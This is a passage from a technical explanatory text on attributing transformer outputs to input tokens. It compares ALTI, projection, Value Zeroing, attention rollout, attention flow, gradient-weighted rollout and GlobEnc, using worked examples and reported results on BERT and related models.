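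BERT's sufficiency score, where lower is better, also improves greatly when L2 distance replaces length, from 0.180 to 0.045, but L1 distance barely improves it further (0.044). Outlier dimensions therefore seem to be the smaller of the two problems, at least in BERT. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that L1 helps less in BERT because its vectors are less anisotropic than those of the other models. When BERT has to decide whether a hidden verb is singular or plural, L1 does not improve on L2 (0.372 against 0.374), and length does comparatively well at 0.273.

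It is less clear that direction accounts for the large increase from 0.134 to 0.300. Switching from length to L2 distance takes direction into account, but it also introduces a cut-off at zero, which removes many tokens from the map. A length is almost never exactly zero, so with the length score nearly every token keeps some credit in every layer. These small scores can accumulate because the experiment combined the maps of all layers before testing them. Testing a length score with its own threshold would have separated the two effects.

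### Projection keeps the sign

A simpler way to account for direction is to project each contribution onto the output and divide by the output's squared length:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{z_{i\leftarrow j}\cdot z_i}{\lVert z_i\rVert_2^2}$$

The result is positive for a contribution that points partly in the output's direction, negative for one that points partly in the opposite direction, and zero for one perpendicular to the output. In the example, the token itself gets 1 and the context gets 0, as with ALTI. The projections, including those of the bias terms, sum to 1, so this score preserves completeness, unlike length and distance.

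ALTI and projection are closely related. When a contribution is small compared with the output, subtracting it shortens the output by approximately its projection:

$$\lVert z\rVert_2-\lVert z-c\rVert_2\approx\frac{c\cdot z}{\lVert z\rVert_2}$$

For small contributions, ALTI with L2 distance is thus roughly the projection with negative values replaced by zero. The two differ mainly in how they treat tokens that oppose the output. *Contribution Weights* objects that distances can't distinguish reinforcing from opposing contributions and don't add up to a meaningful total. ALTI's cut-off partly answers this objection, since opposing vectors normally score zero. But tokens that contribute nothing also score zero, so the map doesn't show which tokens oppose the output.

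Mickus and colleagues used this projection when they split BERT by component. The feed-forward outputs account for 0.4 or more of the vector in most layers, while the attention outputs never average above 0.3. The input embedding's share starts high and falls to 0.045 in the last layer.

*Contribution Weights* applies the same formula to tokens in the attention output of text-generating models. It tests the rankings by setting value vectors to zero at every layer, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked tokens, and measuring how much worse the model predicts the text. Across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, projection generally ranked the tokens best and raw attention weights worst, with length in between. Adding direction improved the ranking more than adding length did. In Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first token, attention weight times length explains 58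 per cent of the variation in projection scores, and attention weight times cosine explains 83 per cent.

This supports the complaint that length leaves out too much, although the experiment ranked tokens by the absolute size of the projection, so it didn't test whether the sign is useful. It also excluded attention sinks from removal and covered attention only, without the residual connection. In BERT, the residual vector is the longest in the sum and largely determines the direction that the other vectors are projected onto.

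### Value Zeroing removes a token and runs the layer again

Length, distance and projection scores cover only the attention block. The feed-forward network that follows is nonlinear, so its output isn't the sum of what it would produce from each contribution separately. Value Zeroing, which Mohebbi and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, avoids this problem by removing a token's contribution and running the rest of the layer.

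Suppose the score is for the contribution of "deep" to "film". In every attention head, the method replaces the value vector of "deep", $x_jW_V^h+b_V^h$, with zeros. It leaves all queries and keys as they were, so the attention weights stay the same. The attention output at "film" then loses exactly one contribution vector:

$$a_i^{\neg j}=a_i-a_{i\leftarrow j}$$

The residual connection adds the original $x_i$ as usual, and the new sum goes through the first normalisation, the feed-forward network and the second normalisation. The result is an alternative output $y_i^{\neg j}$. The score is its cosine distance from the original:

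$$C_{ij}=1-\cos\big(y_i^{\neg j},\,y_i\big)$$

A score of zero means the output still points in the same direction after "deep" is removed. Scaling each row to sum to one makes positions comparable.

Replacing the whole vector $x_j$ would both remove the token's content and change the attention weights, mixing the two effects. Changing only the value vector is a sensible way to isolate what the token contributed, but it holds the attention weights fixed, just as the split does.

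Removal recalculates the standard deviations in both normalisations, so it avoids the error that the split introduces by holding them fixed. It also includes the feed-forward network, which the split leaves out, without requiring a decision about how to divide a nonlinear function's output.

But removal scores are neither complete nor signed. Scores for separate removals don't sum to the output or to the effect of removing everything, and a distance can't show whether a token moved the output towards a result or away from it. A token can even score zero despite contributing to the sum. If its contribution is parallel to the rest of the sum, removing it changes only the sum's length, which the first normalisation then restores. Projection would score that token in proportion to the full length of its contribution.

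In the worked example without the feed-forward block, removing the context changes the output from $(1.22,\,0,\,-1.22)$ to $(1.41,\,-0.71,\,-0.71)$, a cosine distance of 0.13. ALTI and projection gave the context no credit because it doesn't lengthen the output, but it does change the output's direction. To score the token itself, suppose $(5,0,0)$ of its original $(6,0,0)$ came through the residual connection and $(1,0,0)$ through attention. Value Zeroing removes only the attention part, which gives a distance of 0.007. After scaling, the context has about 95 per cent of the credit.

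Much of this reversal comes from the residual connection. Length and ALTI count the residual vector as the token's own contribution, while Value Zeroing leaves it in place and scores only what attention moved. This choice follows from Mohebbi and colleagues' objection to the mixing ratio. A high Value Zeroing score for the context therefore means that other words contributed most of the change in this layer, not necessarily most of the vector.

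Outlier dimensions can distort cosines between different tokens' vectors, so *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* repeated its Value Zeroing tests with normalised vectors, Euclidean distance and rank correlation, and found the same pattern as with cosine distance each time. The suggested reason is that Value Zeroing compares each vector with an altered version of itself, not with another token's vector. However, cosine distance exaggerates large effects. Adding a perpendicular change of a tenth of a vector's length gives a distance of 0.005, while doubling that change gives 0.019, almost four times as much.

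Value Zeroing also takes more computation than the split, which needs one forward pass. It needs a separate run of each layer for every token it removes, although one run gives that token's effect on all positions. For the eight positions of the film review, BERT-base needs 96 single-layer runs, equivalent to eight extra passes through the model. A text of 512 tokens would take the equivalent of 512 extra passes.

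### Sentences in which one word decides the answer

Testing a single layer's map is hard because nobody knows in advance which tokens the layer should draw on. Mohebbi and colleagues therefore chose sentences where the answer depends on a known word. BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which only one member is grammatical, includes "Jeffrey has not passed [MASK] museums." BERT must choose between "these" and "this", and only "museums" shows which is right. They used 4,276 sentences of this kind, half for fine-tuning and half for testing, covering agreement between subjects and verbs, determiners and nouns, and pronouns such as "themselves" and the words they refer to. BERT chose correctly in 96 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and 99 per cent after.

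For each layer, the researchers took the row of the map for [MASK] and measured how much of its total score fell on the cue word. They also measured average precision, which depends only on how highly the cue ranks. Value Zeroing put more weight on the cue than the other layer-by-layer scores, and this also held for RoBERTa and ELECTRA, another encoder. Raw attention did worse than random scores. The lengths of the attention vectors alone did much better, but including the residual connection and the first normalisation in the calculation made it look as if the model didn't use the cue.

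That last result reflects the test as much as the model. When a score includes the residual connection, the [MASK] position itself usually gets most of the row's total, leaving little for any other word. Average precision doesn't fully solve this, since a lone cue that ranks second behind [MASK] can reach only 0.5. Value Zeroing avoids this handicap because it leaves out the residual connection. Its advantage over raw attention and attention lengths is more convincing, because those scores leave it out too.

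Agreement with the expected word is also a test of plausibility, so *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* added a check on the vectors themselves. A probe, a small classifier that reads an internal vector, had to tell from the vector at [MASK] whether the missing word was singular or plural. The measure of success was compression, which is 1 for guessing and rises as the vector makes the answer easier to predict:

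$$\text{compression}=\frac{N\log_2 K}{\text{MDL}}$$

$N$ is the number of examples, $K$ is the number of classes (two here), and MDL is the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels with the probe's help. In the fine-tuned model, compression rose from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9. Value Zeroing also showed more use of the cue in those layers.

The table gives the rank correlation across layers between compression and the score on the cue. GlobEnc is a length-based method that also includes the second layer normalisation, and both it and ALTI appear here with single-layer scores:

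| Score | Pre-trained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Length, attention only | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Length, whole attention block | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Gradient times input | −0.96 | −0.99 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Value Zeroing has the highest correlation, but the correlations overstate the evidence for it. BERT-base has only twelve layers, so the gap between 0.65 and 0.52 means little. Compression also rises steadily with depth, so any score that rises with depth will correlate with it and any score that falls will correlate negatively, which is probably why gradients come so close to −1. In addition, the probe reads everything accumulated at [MASK], including what earlier layers put there, while a single-layer score should register only what this layer adds. A layer that merely passed on the right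 answer would have high compression but should get a low score for the cue. The matching jumps at layers 4 and 9 are better evidence than the correlations, since a jump reflects something that changed in that layer.

### Later uses in speech and grammar

Value Zeroing requires only value vectors, so researchers have applied it beyond BERT. Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) used it on French speech recognition in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*. "Livre" and "livres" sound the same, so a model that writes the right form has to use another word, such as "le" or "les", to determine whether the noun is singular or plural. A spoken word covers about 19 of the encoder's short time slices, so they zeroed all the slices of a word together. They tested 1,000 recordings on five models that had transcribed both words correctly.

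In XLSR-53, an encoder-only model, the cue contributed strongly to the ambiguous word in the middle layers, especially layers 10, 12 and 15. OpenAI's Whisper also has a decoder, which writes the text. Its encoder used the cue hardly more than an untrained network did, except in a few late layers, and its decoder took the grammatical number from the word it had already written. The researchers then ran a test that doesn't depend on any attribution method, silencing the cue in the recording. Whisper's confidence barely changed, but it fell sharply when they blanked out the written cue. In the encoder-only models, silencing the spoken cue caused a significant drop.

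Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, studied what happens when several words give the same information. They took short biographies with two to six cues, words that reveal the person's gender, and had models fill in the last pronoun. BERT drew mostly on the first cue and GPT-2 on the last. Since the first cue is often a name, they replaced names with "he" or "she", and the pattern stayed the same.

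They checked this by replacing a cue's value vector with the one from a gender-reversed version of the text and measuring how far the probability of the right pronoun fell. The results agreed, except that GPT-2 relied more on the first cue when there were only two. Unlike Value Zeroing, this check measures the effect on the model's prediction, but it also leaves the attention weights fixed, so it can't reveal errors that come from assuming they don't change.

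Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues (2025), in *Listening or Reading?*, studied a 7-billion-parameter language model that translates speech by first writing a transcript and then a translation, with the audio still available. Averaged over layers, the audio received only 0.023 of the Value Zeroing score during translation. Training on some deliberately wrong transcripts raised this to 0.051. A low average alone doesn't prove that the model ignores the audio, because transcript tokens can carry information they took from it in earlier layers, but a separate test supports that conclusion. When the researchers corrupted up to 30 per cent of the transcript's words, the original model's translations worsened almost as fast as translations made without the audio, while the retrained model's worsened much more slowly.

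*SPES* (2024), which explains speech-to-text models, cites Value Zeroing as the inspiration for setting the embeddings of earlier output words to zero. But this changes the words' queries and keys as well as their values, so it also changes the attention weights, which Value Zeroing was designed to keep fixed.

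## Combining layer maps by rollout

Only the first layer's local map applies directly to the input tokens, because the vectors entering every later layer already mix tokens. Rollout, the usual way to get global scores from local ones, multiplies the maps of successive layers.

Two layers and two tokens are enough to show how much local and global scores can differ. Suppose the local maps, with a row for each output position, are

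$$C^{1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{2}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

After layer 1, the vector at position 1 is 80 per cent token 1, and the vector at position 2 is 40 per cent token 1. In layer 2, position 2 takes 0.1 from position 1 and 0.9 from itself. Token 1 therefore contributes 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 through position 1 and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 through position 2. Its global score is 0.44, more than four times its local score of 0.1.

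### How mixed the inputs to late layers are

*On Identifiability in Transformers* measured this mixing in BERT-base with a gradient method called Hidden Token Attribution. The method takes the derivative of a late vector with respect to each original embedding and compares the sizes of these derivatives:

$$c^{\ell}_{ik}=\frac{\big\lVert\partial x_i^{\ell}/\partial x_k^{0}\big\rVert_2}{\sum_{m}\big\lVert\partial x_i^{\ell}/\partial x_m^{0}\big\rVert_2}$$

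The score $c^{\ell}_{ik}$ is the share of token $k$ in the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. On 408 examples with an average of 58 tokens, the median share of a position's own token was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the last. A position's own token always contributed more than any other single token in the first three layers, but in the last two layers another token contributed more at 30 per cent of positions.

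Such mixed vectors can still be traced to the token they started from. The researchers trained a linear map from last-layer vectors back to embeddings, and the embedding in the same sentence nearest to the map's output belonged to the right token 93 per cent of the time.

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, applied Hidden Token Attribution to single attention heads, using 1,800 examples from MNLI. They first attributed each head's output to the vectors entering that head. In 90 per cent of heads, these attributions had a correlation above 0.85 with the attention weights. When they attributed the same outputs to the original tokens instead, the median correlation fell below 0.25 in the last four layers. Attention weights therefore indicate fairly well which incoming vectors contribute to a head's output, but in late layers they are a poor guide to which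 input words contribute.

In BERT, for example, heads in early layers attend mostly to preceding words, and heads in later layers attend mostly to following ones. Attributions to the original tokens, however, are split almost evenly between preceding and following tokens after about layer 4, because the following positions already contain context from the preceding ones when the later heads attend to them.

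Hidden Token Attribution covers the feed-forward networks and normalisations as well as attention. But it measures sensitivity to small changes, so it has the general weaknesses of gradients. It also uses lengths, so it can't show which way a token pushed a vector.

### Rollout adds up all the paths

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, treated the network as a graph. Each position in each layer is a node, and each local score is the weight of a link to a position in the layer below. A path from output position $i$ down to token $k$ passes through one position per layer. Its weight is the product of its links, and the global score is the sum over all paths:

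$$R^{L}_{ik}=\sum_{j_1,\dots,j_{L-1}}C^{L}_{i\,j_{L-1}}\cdots C^{2}_{j_2\,j_1}\,C^{1}_{j_1\,k}$$

For the eight-token film review and twelve layers, there are $8^{11}$ paths, or about 8.6 billion, between one output position and one token. Nobody has to list them, because the sum is exactly what matrix multiplication computes:

$$R^{L}=C^{L}\,C^{L-1}\cdots C^{1}$$

In the two-token example, this gives

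$$C^{2}C^{1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.68&0.32\\0.44&0.56\end{pmatrix}$$

The latest layer's map has to come first in the product. Multiplying in the opposite order would give 0.34 instead of 0.44 for the same pair. If every row of every local map sums to one, every row of the product does too, and the scores can be read as shares.

The multiplication works with any local map, and Ferrando and colleagues use it to combine ALTI's. Abnar and Zuidema used the attention weights, averaged over heads, with an identity matrix for the residual connection:

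$$C^{\ell}=0.5\,\bar A^{\ell}+0.5\,I$$

Rollout treats attention as an average of the incoming vectors $X$ with weights $\bar A$, so adding the residual connection gives $\bar A X+X=(\bar A+I)X$. The rows of $\bar A+I$ sum to two, so the matrix is halved. This approximation leaves out the value and output matrices, both normalisations and the feed-forward network.

In long texts, the attention weights may also not be unique. *On Identifiability in Transformers* proves that when a text has more than 65 tokens, a head with 64 dimensions can produce exactly the same output from infinitely many sets of attention weights. These sets would give the same prediction but could give different rollouts. The paper proposes removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and Abnar and Zuidema suggest rollout with these "effective" weights as future work.

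### Attention flow uses the weights as capacities

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed *attention flow*, which treats each link as a pipe and its weight as the pipe's capacity. A token's score is the maximum flow between it and the output position. At every node in between, the flow in must equal the flow out.

A path can carry only as much as its smallest weight. In the two-token example, the route from position 2 to token 1 through position 1 can carry 0.1, the smaller of 0.1 and 0.8. The route through position 2 can carry 0.4, the smaller of 0.9 and 0.4. The total is 0.5, compared with 0.44 from rollout. For token 2, the same calculation gives 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. Flow scores can rank tokens, but they aren't shares of a total. Here they add up to 1.2, because the method computes each flow separately and can use the same capacity for both.

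Abnar and Zuidema estimate that, for $L$ layers and $n$ tokens, rollout takes on the order of $Ln^2$ operations and attention flow $L^2n^4$. Doubling the length of a text therefore multiplies the computation by four for rollout and by sixteen for attention flow. Later studies mostly left attention flow out of their comparisons for this reason.

### Good results on a small model, poor ones on BERT

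Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". It was right 96 per cent of the time. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown token, measured the change in the probability of the correct answer, and compared these effects with the scores for [CLS] on 2,000 sentences. These are the average rank correlations:

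| Score for [CLS] | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Combining layers helps a great deal above the first layer. Layer 1 has no earlier layers to combine with, so rollout differs from raw attention there only by the identity term. Adding that term more than halved the correlation, an early sign that the equal split between attention and the identity was a poor description of the residual connection.

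The advantage almost vanished on a pre-trained model. For DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2, the correlation with gradients in the last layer, measured on 100 sentences, was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow. Abnar and Zuidema urged caution because of the number of simplifying assumptions.

Rollout did worse in erasure tests. Ferrando and colleagues measured a comprehensiveness of 0.074 for rollout on BERT with SST-2, against 0.204 for the length of the gradient. On a singular-or-plural task like the one on which rollout had first done well, the scores were 0.108 and 0.284. ALTI multiplies layer maps in the same way as rollout, yet it beat the gradient on both tasks. Most of rollout's weakness must therefore come from the local maps being multiplied, which is why later methods tried to improve them.

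### What an equal residual share does over twelve layers

Under the equal split, the residual connection passes on half of a position's score in each layer, so the path through the residual connections alone carries $0.5^{12}$ of the score after twelve layers, or about 0.02 per cent. With the mixing ratio of 18.8 per cent that Kobayashi and colleagues measured, the figure is about 8 per cent, as calculated earlier, which is over 300 times as much. This is partly because the measured ratio counts what a position receives from itself through attention as part of what it keeps. Including that contribution in rollout raises its figure only to about 0.03 per cent.

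A token's full score is higher than this, since material can leave a position and return. Suppose that in every layer of the film review, each of the eight positions spreads its attention evenly. With the equal split, rollout gives a position's own token 12.52 per cent after twelve layers and every other token 12.50 per cent. If the local maps instead mix 18.8 per cent per layer, the own token gets 17.3 per cent and the others 11.8. The attention pattern is the same in both cases, but the equal split leaves almost no difference between a word and its context.

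### Deep products make all positions look alike

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, analysed this loss with a standard measure from the theory of Markov chains, the Dobrushin coefficient. It is half the largest total difference between any two rows of a matrix:

$$\kappa(R)=\frac12\max_{i,k}\sum_{j}\lvert R_{ij}-R_{kj}\rvert$$

The coefficient is 1 if two positions have no source in common and 0 if all rows are the same. In the two-token example, it is 0.4 for layer 1 and 0.6 for layer 2. For the product it is 0.68 − 0.44 = 0.24, which is 0.4 × 0.6. In larger matrices, multiplying the coefficients gives only an upper limit. With the equal split, that limit is

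$$\kappa(R^{L})\le\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1+\kappa(\bar A^{\ell})}{2}$$

A softmax gives every token at least a little weight, so every factor is below 1. The product shrinks to zero if the attention coefficients all stay below some fixed value less than 1, but it might not if the factors approach 1 as the layers go on.

Biccari and colleagues then trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. For rollouts averaged over the test data, the coefficient fell from 0.17 with three layers to 0.0000015 with twenty, almost exactly halving with each added layer. This halving is expected if all positions attend in the same way, because then only the identity term distinguishes the rows, and the equal split halves that term at every layer. Much of the speed of the collapse therefore seems to come from the assumed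 0.5. At every depth, the models explained between 69 and 70 per cent of the variation in age.

For a classifier, a coefficient near zero means that rollout gives [CLS] practically the same row as "film" or the full stop, so the map no longer explains anything specific to the position the classifier reads. The shared row can still be uneven. Its total absolute difference from a uniform row was 0.13 to 0.16 in the trained models, compared with 0.018 in untrained ones, so training did affect it.

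It is doubtful that that mark reflects what the predictions depend on. Biccari and colleagues compared the rollout ranking with one from averaged gradients. The two rankings shared on average 50 to 78 per cent of their top six measurements, depending on depth, but their rank correlation over all 72 measurements was close to zero. They therefore treat rollout as a description of how attention spreads through the layers, not as a faithful attribution.

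### Weighting attention by gradients

Ordinary rollout gives the same map whichever class one asks about. It also averages all heads equally, although some may have no effect on the prediction. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, addressed both problems by weighting each entry of each head's map with a gradient:

$$C^{\ell}=I+\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial A^{\ell,h}}\odot \rho^{\ell,h}\right)^{+}$$

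The gradient measures how much the score for class $c$ would change with each attention weight. The matrix $\rho^{\ell,h}$ holds a relevance score for each of these weights, computed backward from the output. The plus sign sets negative products to zero. Multiplying these maps across layers gives the final scores, as in rollout.

*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) simplified the method by replacing $\rho$ with the attention weights, so no layer needs special backward rules.

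They tested both versions on ViT, an encoder that treats patches of an image as tokens, with the ImageNet validation images. They masked between 10 and 90 per cent of each image and recorded the area under the accuracy curve. If a map is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-ranked parts go first and slowly when the lowest-ranked parts go first:

| Method | Highest-ranked first (lower is better) | Lowest-ranked first (higher is better) |
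|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Gradient times relevance, last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| Gradient times relevance, all layers | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Gradient times attention, all layers | 17.32 | 54.61 |

Gradient weighting accounts for most of the improvement in the left-hand column. A single gradient-weighted layer beats rollout over all layers in that column and is only slightly worse in the other. Combining the layers adds one to two points.

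One reason may be that little multiplication takes place. If $E^{\ell}$ is the gradient-weighted part of each map, two layers give

$$(I+E^{2})(I+E^{1})=I+E^{1}+E^{2}+E^{2}E^{1}$$

Chefer and colleagues note that the gradients typically make these entries small. If they are small enough, the last term contributes little, and the row for [CLS] is close to the sum of its local rows across layers. The result then has the weakness that rollout was meant to fix, because local rows in late layers refer to mixtures of input tokens.

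*GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) uses gradients only to give each head a single weight, proportional to the size of its gradients. A head that lowers the predicted class's score can therefore count as much as one that raises it. On small images from 200 classes, GMAR scored better than rollout when the highest-ranked pixels were deleted (10.64 against 12.17, lower is better) and slightly better when they were inserted (12.16 against 11.97, higher is better). Grad-CAM, an older gradient method that doesn't combine attention layers, scored better than both on deletion (10.09).

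GMAR's published update also differs from rollout by adding the identity after multiplying by a layer's attention map, not before. A path that goes through attention in one layer therefore can't follow the residual connection in any later layer. This excludes many of the paths that rollout counts, so comparing GMAR with rollout doesn't isolate the effect of weighting the heads.

### No negative scores and no directions

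All these versions multiply and add only non-negative numbers, so no token can get a negative score. A word that counts against the verdict gets at least as much credit as a word with no effect. Contributions also cannot cancel. If parts of "deep" reach [CLS] through "film" and through the full stop as opposite vectors that sum to zero, rollout still adds two positive products and credits "deep" with both. Chefer and colleagues raised this objection to rollout, but their own method sets negative products to zero, which only discards the opposing evidence.

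Signed local maps, such as those from projection, would allow negative scores but still lose direction, because each map reduces a contribution vector to one number before the next layer. In the two-token example, 0.4 is the share of position 2's vector that came from token 1, but it doesn't give the direction of that contribution. The next layer's matrices may preserve some directions and suppress others, so they could pass on nearly all of token 1's part and almost none of token 2's. Rollout treats both parts as passed on in the same proportion, and no choice of single numbers for the local maps can correct that in general.

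## GlobEnc and the role of the second layer normalisation

If rollout fails because of the maps it multiplies, better maps should improve it. Modarressi and colleagues tested this with GlobEnc, which keeps the multiplication but replaces attention weights with the lengths of contribution vectors at the end of each layer, after the second normalisation. When they built the method up one component at a time, adding the first layer normalisation without the second turned a good map into one that ranked tokens slightly worse than chance.

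### From contribution vectors to the [CLS] row

GlobEnc starts from the contribution vectors $z_{i\leftarrow j}$ that Kobayashi and colleagues obtained by splitting the attention block. The second residual connection adds $z_i$ to the feed-forward output $t_i$, so the contributions enter the sum $v_i=t_i+z_i$ unchanged. GlobEnc then splits the second normalisation in the same way as the first:

$$y_{i\leftarrow j}\approx\frac{z_{i\leftarrow j}-m(z_{i\leftarrow j})}{s(v_i)}\odot\gamma_2,\qquad C^{\ell}_{ij}=\lVert y_{i\leftarrow j}\rVert_2$$

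The lengths form one matrix per layer, and GlobEnc multiplies the matrices as in rollout. For a classifier, the explanation is the [CLS] row of the product. The film review gives twelve 8 × 8 matrices, and the row has one score for each of the eight tokens. GlobEnc doesn't need to add an identity matrix, because the contributions already include the residual connections. The published formula doesn't scale each matrix row to sum to one, so the scores rank the tokens but aren't shares of a total.

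### What is left of the feed-forward network

The equation for $y_{i\leftarrow j}$ has an approximation sign because it leaves out the feed-forward output. The full output of the layer is

$$y_i=\sum_{j}y_{i\leftarrow j}+\frac{t_i-m(t_i)}{s(v_i)}\odot\gamma_2+\text{bias terms}$$

GlobEnc drops the middle term because the nonlinear feed-forward network can't be split in the same way. Its contributions therefore don't add up to the layer's output, so it lacks the completeness of the attention-block split. Mickus and colleagues' split by component showed that the missing part isn't small.

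Modarressi and colleagues note that the feed-forward network keeps some influence through $s(v_i)$, since $v_i$ includes $t_i$. But the method divides every contribution to a position by the same number, so the network can only scale a whole row of the map, not change the order of the tokens within it. A larger row gives its position more weight when rollout multiplies the map by the next layer's. If each row were scaled to sum to one, the network would have no effect.

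In the earlier three-dimensional example, the token's own share was $(1.63,\,-0.82,\,-0.82)$ and the context's share was $(-0.41,\,0.82,\,-0.41)$, which together made $z_i=(1.22,\,0,\,-1.22)$. Let the second scale be 1. If the feed-forward network returns zero, $s(v_i)$ is 1 and the two contributions have lengths 2 and 1. If the network returns a copy of $z_i$, $s(v_i)$ doubles and the lengths halve to 1 and 0.5, so the context still has a third of the total. If the network returns $-2z_i$, the layer's output points in the opposite direction to the first case, but $s(v_i)$ is again 1, so GlobEnc produces the same map as when the network returns zero.

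### Adding one component at a time

Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on SST-2, on MNLI and on HateXplain, a dataset for detecting hate speech. For each validation example, they rolled out several kinds of layer maps and compared the [CLS] row with gradient times input for the correct class. The table gives the average rank correlations:

| What each layer's map includes | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
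|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, fixed residual | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths, fixed residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
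| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The second row is ordinary rollout. Its correlation on SST-2 is negative. Abnar and Zuidema found a slightly positive one, but they used DistilBERT and a simpler gradient score.

The third row keeps the attention weights and corrects only the balance between a position and its context. For each position, the researchers took the mixing ratio $\hat r_i$ from GlobEnc's own layer map. They removed the attention that the position pays to itself, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and called the result $A'$:

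$$C_{ij}=\begin{cases}\hat r_i\,A'_{ij} & j\neq i\\ 1-\hat r_i & j=i\end{cases}$$

This raises the correlation on SST-2 from −0.24 to 0.19, even though the weights on the other tokens keep their proportions. The same correction also improves the correlation for vector lengths, from 0.48 with a fixed residual to 0.73 with the measured one. A fixed residual is only slightly better than none for vector lengths, and it is worse than none for attention weights on SST-2.

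Most of GlobEnc's advantage over rollout comes from vector lengths and the measured residual. Including both normalisations raises the correlation by 0.04 on SST-2, 0.03 on MNLI and 0.06 on HateXplain, compared with including neither. The correlations vary between sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.12 for GlobEnc on SST-2, but the averages over 872 sentences are precise enough to distinguish a gain of 0.04 from chance.

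The same drop and recovery occur in BERT-large and in ELECTRA, where the gain from including both normalisations is often larger:

| Model and task | Neither normalisation | First only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, SST-2 | 0.77 | −0.07 | 0.83 |
| BERT-large, MNLI | 0.66 | −0.35 | 0.77 |
| BERT-large, HateXplain | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, SST-2 | 0.54 | −0.24 | 0.64 |
| ELECTRA, MNLI | 0.54 | −0.16 | 0.68 |
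| ELECTRA, HateXplain | 0.44 | −0.07 | 0.47 |

All these figures measure agreement with one gradient score. Both that score and GlobEnc's scores are vector lengths, so neither method shows whether a word supports the model's prediction or counts against it. A correlation of 0.77 means only that the two methods largely agree on which words matter.

### Why the layers have to be combined

Modarressi and colleagues also compared single-layer maps with rolled-out ones on SST-2, again using the [CLS] row:

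| Map | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector lengths, single layer | −0.50 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Vector lengths, rolled out | −0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| With measured residual, single layer | −0.48 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| With measured residual, rolled out | −0.48 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| GlobEnc, single layer | −0.47 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| GlobEnc, rolled out | −0.47 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

In the last layer, the single-layer map reaches 0.41 and the rolled-out map reaches 0.77. This gap is expected because the rows of a single-layer map from a late layer score mixtures of words.

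The three single-layer maps perform almost identically, even though their rolled-out versions differ a lot. The residual connection explains much of this. It adds $x_i$ only to position $i$'s own contribution, so in the [CLS] row of one layer it changes only the score of [CLS] and leaves the ranking of the words the same. In a product of layers, however, the residual determines how much of the score at "meaningful" stays with that word and how much goes to its neighbours, and an error in this balance accumulates from layer to layer.

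The rolled-out correlations rise steeply in the first few layers and then level off. GlobEnc's correlation reaches 0.74 by layer 6 and gains only 0.03 more by layer 12. The researchers conclude that BERT identifies the decisive tokens within the first few layers and then only slightly adjusts their order, but add that the model's decision can still change in later layers.

The curves may level off partly because the multiplication tends to make all rows alike. Once the rows are alike, further layers can't change the order of the tokens much. The published maps for layer 12 suggest this happens, because the other positions draw on the same sentiment words as [CLS]. The curves would then be flat even if the later layers used the words quite differently.

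In the example "a deep and meaningful film.", [CLS] at first draws almost entirely on itself. In deeper layers its score shifts towards "meaningful", and in "big fat waste of time." it shifts towards "waste". These maps look sensible, which is evidence only that they are plausible.

### Five seconds against two hours

To check the maps of single layers, Modarressi and colleagues needed a yardstick for every pair of positions, which ordinary saliency doesn't provide. They adapted Hidden Token Attribution by taking derivatives across one layer at a time and multiplying them by the layer's input:

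$$c^{\ell}_{i\leftarrow j}=\left\lVert\frac{\partial x_i^{\ell}}{\partial x_j^{\ell-1}}\odot x_j^{\ell-1}\right\rVert_F$$

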